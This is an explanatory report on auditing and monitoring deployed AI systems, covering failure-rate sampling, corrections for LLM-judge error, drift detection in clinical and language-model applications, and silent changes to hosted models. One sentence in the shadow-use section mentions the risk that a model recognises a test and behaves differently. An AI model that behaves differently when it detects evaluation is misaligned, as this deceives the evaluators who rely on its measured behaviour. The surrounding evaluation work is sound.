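An audit starts with a written definition of failure. The retailer's definition should include refusing a refund that was due, which an audit of payments alone would miss. The auditor then lists every task that ended during the period, including those that customers abandoned, and draws a random sample from the list.

As in a test before launch, the retailer should oversample large refunds and reweight the results. Suppose 160 of the 8,000 requests are for more than £500. The retailer checks all of these and a random 400 of the other 7,840, and finds eight failures among the large requests and 12 among the ordinary ones. Each failure counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

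estimated failures = sum over the failures found of 1 / (chance of selection)

Every large request was selected, so each failure among them counts once. Each ordinary request had a 400/7,840 chance of selection, so each failure found among them represents 19.6 failures. The estimated total is 8 + 12 × 19.6, or about 243 failures, which is 3.0% of requests. The 95% interval is about 1.4% to 4.7%, and all of that uncertainty comes from the ordinary requests.

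The calculation works only if every task had a known chance of selection above zero. For this reason, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) recommend random audits by people as the default in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*. The validity of these audits depends on a procedure the evaluator controls. If clerks choose the cases that look suspicious, nobody can tell how many failures each case represents.

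Auditors can also concentrate on the tasks whose outcomes are hardest to predict, but the gain may be small. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, giving every task the same chance of being audited produced a variance only 7.7% higher than the best possible allocation did.

Graders should not see the assistant's confidence, the clerk's decision or any automatic verdict, because these could influence them. Netflix has at least three graders rate each of about 300 messages a week and takes the majority view. It samples messages that its automatic checker rejected as well as those it passed, so graders can find both wrongly rejected and wrongly passed messages. Graders' errors matter most when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 1% and graders wrongly fail 1% of good work, the measured rate will be about 2%.

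An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a single look at the data, so it is unreliable when checked repeatedly. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recalculated the interval after every task, up to 3,000 tasks. The interval contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, a wider interval designed for continuous checking, did so in 99.5%.

### Failures per unit of exposure

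The choice of unit, such as a single claim or a whole response, can change which system looks better. In 2025, OpenAI published factual error rates for ChatGPT's live traffic. Its o3 model got 12.7% of claims wrong, slightly less than GPT-4o's 12.9%. But 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major error, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's. A user who relies on whole answers would care more about the error rate per response.

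Pan and colleagues give a full example of an exposure-based rate, using test drives of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California. Companies testing there had to report disengagements, which are exits from autonomous mode rather than crashes. Four companies reported 479 disengagements between December 2017 and November 2019, and the exposure is the mileage they recorded.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval for the change |
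|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements in roughly 98,000 miles, so its rate was seven times as high.

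To find out whether the cars were improving, Pan and colleagues fitted a model to each company's monthly totals:

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × e^(α + βt)

Here α sets the starting rate, and β is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate, so a negative β means improvement. For Waymo, β was −0.021. The simplest version of the model assumes that counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Under that assumption, the standard error was 0.011, so β was 1.9 standard errors below zero, which is borderline statistically significant.

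Real counts often vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. A bad month might follow a change of route or a faulty software update that affects many cars. The dispersion φ measures this extra variation:

φ = sum of ((observed − expected)² / expected) / degrees of freedom

The degrees of freedom are the number of monthly counts minus the number of values fitted to them. If the Poisson assumption holds, φ is about 1, but for Waymo it was 2.03. Multiplying the standard error by √2.03 raises it to 0.016, which puts the trend 1.3 standard errors from zero. Chance could easily produce a trend of that size. Cruise and Pony AI still show a clear improvement after the same correction. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo's record justified further monitoring but not a claim of progress.

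The correction widens the intervals but doesn't explain the extra variation, and monthly totals don't show differences between individual cars. Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of failure, because a car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over. The clerk's overrides are a similarly incomplete measure of the refund assistant's failures.

An equivalent record for an AI agent would have an entry for every task, whether or not anything went wrong. Pan and colleagues want each entry to link the task and the exact system configuration to the exposure. It would list the information the agent retrieved, the tools it used, the memories it changed, the permissions the system checked, any handoffs or human interventions, and the effects on the outside world. For failures, it would add the severity, the recovery and the repair. The retailer could then calculate wrong payments per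 1,000 tool calls before and after a new prompt. Pan and colleagues know of no public collection of such records for agents, so the retailer can't yet compare its rate with a typical one from published research.

### Correcting an LLM judge

People can grade a few hundred tasks a month, while an LLM judge can grade every task. End-state checks are more dependable where they apply, but they can't easily verify whether the assistant explained the policy correctly.

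Judges also make mistakes. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, used a second model to review suspicious passes and found 143 that the evidence didn't support. In many cases, the judge had accepted plausible text as proof that the agent had done the work. Because of such errors, the share of tasks a judge flags can differ from the failure rate. A correction that epidemiologists have used for imperfect medical tests since 1978 can convert that share into an estimate of the failure rate.

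Two error rates describe the judge. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of good work that it correctly passes. To estimate them, the retailer has people grade a calibration set of tasks that the judge has also graded. Then

failure rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes the same formula with the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity:

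failure rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose the judge flags 8% of tasks, catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successful tasks. The failure rate is then (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. Out of 1,000 tasks, 40 would fail and 960 would succeed. The judge would flag 32 of the failures and 48 of the successes, so most of its 80 flags would be false alarms.

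The result is sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the judge wrongly flags 6% of good work instead of 5%, the same 8% flag rate implies a failure rate of only 2.7%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, therefore give an interval that allows for uncertainty in the calibration set as well as in the flag rate. The variance is approximately

(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − f)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + f² × a(1 − a)/m₁) / (a + b − 1)²

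where p is the flag rate over n tasks, f is the failure rate, a is the sensitivity, b is the specificity, and the calibration set contains m₁ failures and m₀ good results. Grading more tasks with the judge shrinks only the first term.

The estimate in the example is 4% plus or minus 3.1 percentage points, based on a random calibration set of 400 tasks and 8,000 others that only the judge has graded. If the retailer used only the 400 human grades, the margin would be 1.9 points. The correction removes the judge's bias but adds so much uncertainty that the retailer would be better off without the judge.

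Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge estimates the failure rate better than human grades alone. By their condition, if the failure rate is 4% and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad work, the judge must be about 97% accurate. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so whether the corrected judge is better depends on the task as well as the judge.

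### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction makes better use of the same grades. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the judge's flag rate and subtract its average error, which they measure on the tasks that people have also graded. They call this error the rectifier. The method generalises a technique from survey sampling and requires no assumptions about how the judge works:

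failure rate = flag rate on the other tasks − (flag rate on the audited tasks − human failure rate on the audited tasks)

Suppose people find 18 failures among 400 randomly chosen tasks, or 4.5%, and the judge flags 34 of the same tasks, or 8.5%. The judge's rate is 4 percentage points too high. If it flags 8% of the other 8,000 tasks, the estimate is 8% − 4%, or 4%. The human grades alone would give 4.5%, but the judge's lower rate on the other tasks suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly more bad work than usual.

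Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples this method is always more precise than the correction from sensitivity and specificity. They also describe a tuned version that gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are a poor guide:

failure rate = human rate + λ × (flag rate on the other tasks − flag rate on the audited tasks)

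The best value of λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. Here it is about 0.37, so the estimated failure rate is 4.5% + 0.37 × (8% − 8.5%), or 4.3%. The table shows the margins for the judge in the example, assuming a true failure rate of 4%.

| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human grades alone | ±1.9 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | ±3.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.4 |
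| Tuned version | ±1.6 |

Only the tuned version does better than the human grades alone. With it, the judge helps as much as about 155 extra human grades would. That is useful if each grade takes a clerk ten minutes, but it hardly replaces the audit. A more accurate judge would help more.

### When the judge's errors change

Both corrections assume that something stays the same between the calibration set and the live work. The older formula assumes this of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and prediction-powered inference assumes it of the gap between the judge's flag rate and the true failure rate. Suppose the judge keeps its 80% sensitivity and 5% false-positive rate, but the assistant's failure rate rises from 4% to 10%. The judge now flags 12.5% of tasks. The older formula correctly gives 10%, while prediction-powered inference with last month's rectifier subtracts 4 points and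 gives 8.5%. Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula for this reason. If the retailer uses prediction-powered inference, it can avoid this error by drawing a fresh random audit from each period it reports on.

The formula with sensitivity and specificity gives a wrong estimate if the judge's error rates have changed since they were measured. If an update to the judge raises its false-positive rate from 5% to 7%, the judge will flag 9.9% of tasks while the assistant's failure rate is still 4%. With the old error rates, the estimate would be 6.6%, and the retailer might withdraw a version of the assistant that had not got worse.

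*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes detecting changes in an AI judge by having the current judge regularly regrade a fixed set of tasks with human grades. Since neither the tasks nor the human grades change, any systematic shift in the scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method identified a change in the judge in all 60 trials.

A fixed set can't reveal every problem, because even an unchanged judge may become less accurate when the work changes. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how new user behaviour or new policies can reduce a judge's agreement with people. If the retailer starts to sell concert tickets, it will need a fresh audit to see how well the judge handles ticket refunds, because its old set contains only clothing refunds.

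A judge's error rates can also vary widely within a single month. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Length may not be the cause, since longer runs may differ in other ways. In a simulation with four agents, correcting every agent's score with the same two error rates produced average errors of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random human audits, the average error stayed below 0.3 points.

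Measuring the judge's errors separately for each kind of task takes many human grades. When Ameur and colleagues divided tasks into 48 kinds, even 4,800 human grades adequately covered only 80.5% of the work.

The danger is greatest when the retailer compares two versions of its assistant, because one version's writing may be easier for the judge to grade. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the resulting error is proportional to 1 / (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so a weak judge magnifies it. In a test on biology questions, using the same calibration set for two models led to the less accurate one being favoured with high confidence. The retailer therefore needs a separate human-graded sample for each version.

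### Shadow use, staged rollout and randomised comparison

An audit measures the version already in service. The retailer can test a new version on real work in three ways, which differ in how much they expose customers to its mistakes.

| Method | Cost | Privacy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow use | Two systems to run, plus grading of answers nobody uses | A second system, and perhaps a second supplier, handles customers' data | Results as fast as people can grade them, but no customer reactions |
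| Staged rollout | Monitoring, a way to switch back, and compensation for early mistakes | Only the selected customers' data goes to the new version | Long at small stages, because few requests arrive |
| Randomised comparison | Two live systems and grades for both groups | Records must link each customer to a version and an outcome | Until both groups are large enough and late disputes have arrived |

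In shadow use, the new version answers real requests, but its answers go to the evaluators while the current version serves the customer. A variant, replaying old requests, produces results sooner. Before releasing a model, OpenAI has it respond to past conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch*, the company tested this method on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing any data from live use.

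*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Using real conversations also reduces the risk that a model recognises a test and behaves differently, a concern that Rao and colleagues raise about evaluations before release. However, OpenAI points out that outside evaluators generally can't repeat such work, because developers can't share private conversations with them.

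Replay is harder when the agent takes actions, because the evaluator has to block real payments and simulate the database's response. If the new assistant asks for a receipt where the old one asked for an order number, the customer's recorded reply no longer fits. Shadow use has the same problem after the first message, so it works best for decisions the assistant makes in one step.

A staged rollout moves a small share of real customers to the new version, perhaps 1% at first and then 10%. This limits the damage from a serious fault, but a small stage provides little evidence about rare faults. At 2,000 requests a week, a 1% stage handles 20. By the rule of three, the retailer needs 300 requests without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is under 1%, which would take 15 weeks at the 1% stage or a week and a half at 10%. The retailer should choose the early customers at random,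 because volunteers may be more patient or have simpler requests.

A randomised comparison assigns each customer a version at random during the same period, so a holiday rush or a policy change affects both groups. Netflix used this design to compare its messages with no messages at all. The messages raised viewing of unfamiliar titles by 0.2% and the number of visits in which a member found something to play by 0.3%. Effects this small can be detected only with a very large number of users. The test measured whether the messages were useful, so the company still needed its weekly audits to find out how often they were faulty.

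The retailer needs 2,900 graded requests per version to detect a fall from 80% to 77%, and collecting them would take nearly three weeks of all its traffic. It should assign each customer, rather than each request, to a version, because someone who writes twice about the same order could otherwise receive two different decisions.

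## Detecting drift in inputs and results

An audit measures the refund assistant's failure rate for one month, but drift can raise the rate later. To notice this early, the retailer has to keep comparing recent work with a baseline.

### Three kinds of change

Input drift is a change in the mix of requests a system receives. After Christmas, for example, a retailer gets more requests to return presents bought with gift cards. The right way to handle each request stays the same, and the retailer can see the new mix as soon as the requests come in.

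In concept drift, the correct answer to the same request changes. If the retailer extends its return period from 30 days to 60, the assistant should now accept a return made on day 45. The requests and the assistant's replies look the same as before, so only comparing the replies with correct answers reveals the problem.

The system's own data and tools can also change. The order database might stop supplying delivery dates, or the search index might still contain last year's policy because an update failed. Missing fields, slow responses and tool errors show up in technical logs, but a stale index may not. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) separates stale-index failures from model drift because different teams have to fix them.

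| What changes | Incoming requests | Fixed test cases | Audited failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requests | Look different | Still pass | Rises if the new mix is harder |
| The right answers | Look the same | Still pass until someone updates the answers | Rises |
| The system's data or tools | Look the same | Fail if they use the affected part | Rises |

Input data can shift even when the customers haven't changed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a credit model that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks the whole population for marketing, everyone gains an enquiry and seems riskier, although nothing about them has changed. Statistics on the inputs can't distinguish this from a real change in the applicants, so someone has to investigate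 the cause.

### The population stability index

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current applicants resemble the people whose records they used to build a credit model. The retailer can apply it to types of request:

PSI = sum over types of (p − q) × ln(p/q)

Here q is a type's share of requests in the baseline period and p is its share now.

| Type of request | Baseline | January | Contribution to PSI |
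|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |
| Late parcel | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Wrong size | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Gift-card order | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |

The total for January is 0.098. By a convention from 1994, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 needs investigation, and a higher value may mean rebuilding the model. January's total therefore needs no action, but if this is the assistant that fails on every gift-card order, its failure rate has doubled from 10% to 20%.

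A much larger shift can be harmless. Suppose a courier strike moves 25 percentage points of requests from damaged goods to late parcels. The PSI is 0.40, yet the failure rate stays at 10% because the assistant handles both types correctly. The PSI measures only how far the shares move, regardless of how well the assistant handles each type. A more useful calculation multiplies each type's new share by its failure rate in the last audit and adds the results, which correctly gives 20% for January and 10% for the strike. This works as long as the failure rate within each type stays the same.

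The fixed limits also don't adjust for sample size. With no real change, the PSI averages roughly (number of types − 1) / n for n requests, or about 0.18 for ten types and 50 requests. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) simulated this case a million times in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, and the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples. With 100 requests, it did so in under 1%.

Monitoring many fields every day makes false alarms more likely. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 fields and no drift, using a population stability index (PSI) limit of 0.2. With 50 records a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records a day, it raised an alarm on 1.6 days on average, and with 300, on none.

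### Two-sample tests and text embeddings

A two-sample test takes sample size into account. It calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same population. For a numeric variable such as order value, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 60% of baseline orders and 45% of recent ones were for £50 or less, the gap at £50 is 15 percentage points.

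For types of request, the retailer can use a chi-squared test. If the baseline is large enough to treat its shares as exact, the formula is

χ² = n × sum over types of (p − q)² / q

For the January figures, χ² is 0.125 × n, where n is the number of requests. With four types, a value above 7.81 is significant at the 5% level, so 63 requests are enough to detect the shift that the PSI rule did not flag. But in a month with 8,000 requests, a move of two percentage points from damaged goods to late parcels gives a χ² of 18.7, which is also significant. Potgieter and colleagues therefore test whether any type's share has moved by more than a tolerance the user chooses in advance, such as five percentage points.

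Testing each field separately can miss a change in how the fields combine. For example, gift-card orders might stay at 10% of requests and partial refunds at 20%, while many more gift-card customers start asking for partial refunds.

Free text has no ready-made categories, so engineers often convert each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They can measure the distance between the average embedding of the baseline and that of recent requests, but the average may stay the same while the requests become more varied. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares individual requests instead:

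MMD² = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If the averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.12. To check whether chance could explain this, the engineer pools the requests, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates MMD², perhaps 100 times. If almost none of the random splits gives a value as high as 0.12, the requests have probably changed. Another method trains a classifier to distinguish old requests from new ones and raises an alarm if the classifier is right much more often than chance.

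Singh also tested how well such methods detect real drift by gradually raising the ages in the census records. For a 20-year shift, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the drift days and the classifier on up to 46%, while MMD with its default settings almost never did. A change in a single field favours a test that examines each field separately, so these results are weak evidence about how MMD would perform on text.

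### Sentinel cases

Sentinel cases are fixed requests with known correct answers that the retailer runs through its system on a schedule, perhaps every night. Because the requests never change, a lasting rise in failures must come from the system, its data or its tools. The retailer should run them against the live order database and search index, with payments blocked, because a separate test copy might not have the fault.

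If a change breaks 5% of requests, a random set of 20 cases has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a set of 50 has a 92% chance. If the assistant sometimes fails at random, the retailer needs to run each case several times and compare the number of failures with the usual number.

Sentinel cases can't reveal input drift, and they reveal concept drift only if someone keeps the answers up to date. If the right answer for a return on day 45 is still listed as "refuse" after the return period becomes 60 days, an assistant that applies the old limit will pass that case every night while wrongly refusing real customers. Linking each case to a policy clause helps, because whoever edits the clause then knows which answers to review. Pan and colleagues list sentinel-case errors, changes in embeddings, and declining performance while inputs stay stable as signs of drift. A retailer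 that monitors only one of these will miss some kinds of change.

### Daily tests and the CUSUM rule

Running an ordinary significance test every day at the 5% level produces a false alarm every 20 days on average. The chance of at least one in 30 days is 79% (1 − 0.95^30). If 14 independent fields are each tested this way, the chance of at least one false alarm on any single day is 51%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, so each of the 14 fields is tested at 0.36%. This reduces false alarms but makes each test less sensitive. Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the study's detailed tables don't support this, because they show identical counts with and without it.

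Separate daily tests also ignore history. Several slightly bad weeks in a row can be strong evidence of a decline even if none of them is alarming alone. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) rule adds up the excess failures:

S now = max(0, S before + failures − expected failures − k)

The rule raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is usually half the increase the user wants to detect. Resetting negative sums to zero prevents a good period from hiding a later decline.

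Suppose the retailer audits 100 random refunds a week and expects four failures, with a standard deviation of about two. To detect a rise to six failures, it sets k to one, so each week it adds the number of failures minus five. It sets h to ten, or five standard deviations.

| Week | Failures | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 7 | 9 | 12 |

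The alarm is triggered in week 7. A rule applied to each week separately, with a threshold of three standard deviations above normal (ten failures), would not have triggered by then.

The threshold determines the number of false alarms and the delay in detecting a shift. SAS, a statistical software company, defines the average run length as the expected number of samples before an alarm, which should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, a chart that detects changes in both directions has an average run length of 465 checks when k is half a standard deviation and the threshold, h, is five. The same theory gives approximate run lengths for lower thresholds.

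| h, in standard deviations | Checks between false alarms | Checks to detect a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 6 |
| 4 | 168 | 8 |
| 5 | 465 | 10 |

465 weekly checks take about nine years. The retailer would probably accept more false alarms, because ten weeks of extra wrong refunds may cost more than an unnecessary investigation.

*KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, measured this trade-off in 48 simulated runs across 16 diseases. Raising the threshold from four to eight standard deviations reduced false alarms from 59 to 11. However, the average delay rose from 1.46 to 2.87 monitoring periods, and the tool detected the shift in 38 runs instead of 41. At the lower threshold, the average run length without a shift was only ten periods, far below the textbook's figure. The two figures are not directly comparable because *KAISEN* used a different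 allowance, but the gap is still a reason to test a threshold on past data before relying on it.

A CUSUM chart that runs for long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. Some newer methods instead limit the chance of ever raising one. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested such a method on a language model answering questions that became harder partway through. Adding another model's predicted grades to a small number of human grades made the method raise the alarm sooner, and the false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% limit.

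### Late results and related requests

All these rules depend on knowing which results were wrong, and that information can arrive late. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, studied four clinical AI systems in one healthcare organisation. The outcome was typically known within one to three days for a model that predicted transfers to intensive care, but only after two to eight weeks for one that supported diagnosis. Banks may wait 12 months to learn whether a borrower has defaulted.

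Recent work looks better than it is because some failures haven't come to light yet. The retailer should compare each week's refunds with earlier weeks' refunds at the same age. If 12 customers have disputed last week's refunds after seven days, and earlier weeks each had six disputes at that point, disputes have doubled, even if the earlier weeks eventually reached 20 each. This comparison assumes that customers complain as quickly as before. A random human audit avoids the wait when a clerk can check the answer immediately.

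Some results never arrive, and the system can affect those that do. If a hospital's alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early, the patient may never develop the predicted illness, and the alert will look like a false alarm.

Successive requests are also related. A lost delivery van can produce dozens of similar requests in two days, and one customer may write five times about the same order. The weekly failure count then varies more than it would if requests were independent. If the true variance is twice the assumed variance, the chart that was expected to give a false alarm every 465 checks on average will give one about every 47.

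The retailer can reduce this problem by estimating the standard deviation from past stable weeks and counting each incident once. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for a change in how each interaction depends on the ones before it. The retailer could apply this idea by forecasting each day's failures from recent days and the season, then applying CUSUM to the forecast errors. But if the forecast adapts too quickly, it will treat a slow decline as normal.

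### Clinical models in use

Hospitals have some of the best records of drift, because they use prediction models for years and later learn what happened to the patients. An early case involves the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff about possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that the new patients may have made the model less accurate, but that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short. The nurses' complaints therefore showed that the alerts were a burden, but not that the model had become less accurate.

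Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated version 2 in 227,091 hospital stays across four US health systems. Version 2's AUROC for separating patients who develop sepsis from those who don't ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The study still found many false alerts and large differences between institutions, and recommends that each hospital validate the model locally.

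*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a much larger system, which scores more than five million US veterans on their risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. Of the patients the system placed in the top tenth for risk, 18.3% had one of these outcomes in the first year of the study and 14.3% in the last. This drop meant about 18,288 more false positives.

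Overall accuracy didn't reveal the change. It was 89.87% in both years, according to the study's figures, because fewer missed cases offset the extra false positives. The outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0% of patients, but the system still placed a tenth of patients in the high-risk group. The decline occurred mainly during the pandemic. The study appeared in August 2025, more than four years after the last outcomes in its data.

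Input monitoring would have detected a change during the pandemic, when 19 of the model's inputs shifted markedly, including telehealth use and hospital admissions. But when Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs they suspected of causing its decline, its performance fell just as much. So even when an input alarm coincides with worse results, it may not show how to fix the model.

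In Kopanitsa's study, the systems' own data showed that all four models became less well calibrated over the 18 to 24 months that the developers left them unchanged. Kopanitsa measured this with the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and lower when they are too extreme. For the intensive-care model, the slope fell from 1.01 before launch to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 later, while its AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 and then 0.78.

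Missing and late inputs, such as pending laboratory results, tracked the loss of calibration much more closely than changes in the patients did. They can also be detected immediately, without waiting for outcomes. A radiology model in the study was an exception, losing more of its ability to rank patients as its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.79. The study is observational, so it can't establish that the missing data caused the decline.

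Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model has got worse. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on records from 2018 to 2023. The model's ranking of patients improved slightly, with AUROC rising from 0.860 to 0.875, but its average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. A manager using it to plan beds would have been much worse off.

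Only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US medical regulator had a plan for catching such changes, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper recommends separate tests for changes in the data and for loss of performance.

### Language model applications

There is less evidence from language model applications. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, only nine evaluated it in live production, and 45 had no formal evaluation. Most of the evidence on generative AI came from vendors and other non-academic sources.

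Microsoft's *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, which monitors an office assistant with hundreds of millions of users without letting engineers read their requests. A language model inside the protected system labels each request on dimensions such as purpose, subject, tone and expected length. These labels and directly measured properties such as word count make up 21 dimensions, and they are the only information that leaves the protected system.

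ProxyDrift then compares the labels of live requests with those of a test set. For each dimension, it calculates

alignment = 1 − distance between the two distributions / average distance after random shuffling

A score of 1 means the test set and live use have identical distributions, and 0 means the test set is no closer to live use than a random rearrangement of its own labels is. The overall score is an average across dimensions, with less weight given to those that overlap.

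Microsoft's old hand-made test set of requests to create Excel files scored only 0.284 for similarity to a week of live traffic in April 2026. A synthetic set built to match that traffic scored 0.917. An LLM judge rated the assistant's accuracy at 4.29 out of 5 on the old set and 3.71 on the synthetic one, so the old tests probably made the assistant look better than it was. But the synthetic requests may also differ from real ones in ways the labels don't capture. The comparison used a single week, so it can't show whether the old set ever resembled live use or, if it did, when it stopped.

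Levit and colleagues leave the link between the labels and the quality of live work mostly to future research, but one case suggests it could be useful. Among 2,346 questions about Excel files, users gave more negative ratings when the answer depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell styling, though none of these differences was statistically significant at the 5% level. Engineers investigated and found that the software was removing some of this information to save space before the model received the file. After they restored formulas and filter settings, the assistant gave satisfactory answers to three of five sampled formula questions and two of five filter questions that users had rated badly.

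Many failures are noticed only when someone looks for them or complains. Bajaj classified 36 publicly documented AI incidents and found that 53% had set off no alert. Incidents that reach courts and regulators are not a random sample, so the share in ordinary use could be quite different. Bajaj also cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five periods while the variety of its output fell by a factor of 6.5. A monitor that tracked only accuracy would have missed this drop, which might not matter for refund decisions but would for an assistant that writes product descriptions.

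## Detecting silent changes in a hosted model or product

Many organisations rent a language model from a supplier. Their software sends requests to an endpoint, an online address for a named model, but the organisations can't see the machines behind it. If a retailer's refund assistant gets worse even though the retailer's staff have changed nothing, the cause may be an unannounced change by the supplier.

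### How behaviour changes under the same name

An endpoint can pass the usual checks for speed and availability while the model behind it behaves differently. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists many possible causes. The supplier may replace the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, or compress the model by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantisation). New serving software or a different type of processor can alter the rounding in the model's arithmetic. A router may also send some requests to servers with a different configuration.

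The developer of a finished product, such as a chatbot or coding assistant, can also change its default settings, including how long the model reasons before it answers. The developer can change the system prompt too, which is the standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message. In 2025, the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt on three occasions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

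Some suppliers offer dated versions of a model and promise not to change them. Using a dated version protects the retailer from planned upgrades but not from faults in the supplier's servers.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Concern about changing models became widespread in July 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to four, because the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step and answered only yes or no. On another arithmetic task, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers changed between the two versions.

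The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argues that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of capability that many readers inferred. Developers regularly give a model extra training to adjust how it responds, and this can hide an ability without removing it. The first draft of the study asked only about prime numbers, so the right answer was always "prime". The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The essay also tested 500 composite numbers and found that both versions of both models were about equally bad at telling primes from composites.

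The accuracy figures above come from a later version of the study that added 500 composite numbers, so the earlier lack of composites can't fully explain the fall. The two tests may disagree because they used different composites. The essay used only numbers with no factor below 30, while the study drew from all composites, including even numbers, which the March version recognised easily. The June version's 51% is roughly the score from answering "composite" every time.

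A change in a model's behaviour can disrupt a working product as much as a loss of capability. In the study's programming test, the June version of GPT-4 often added text around its code. The researchers counted these replies as failures because they would no longer run as programs, but didn't check whether the code itself was correct. Software that ran the replies directly would have broken, even if removing the extra text was enough to fix it.

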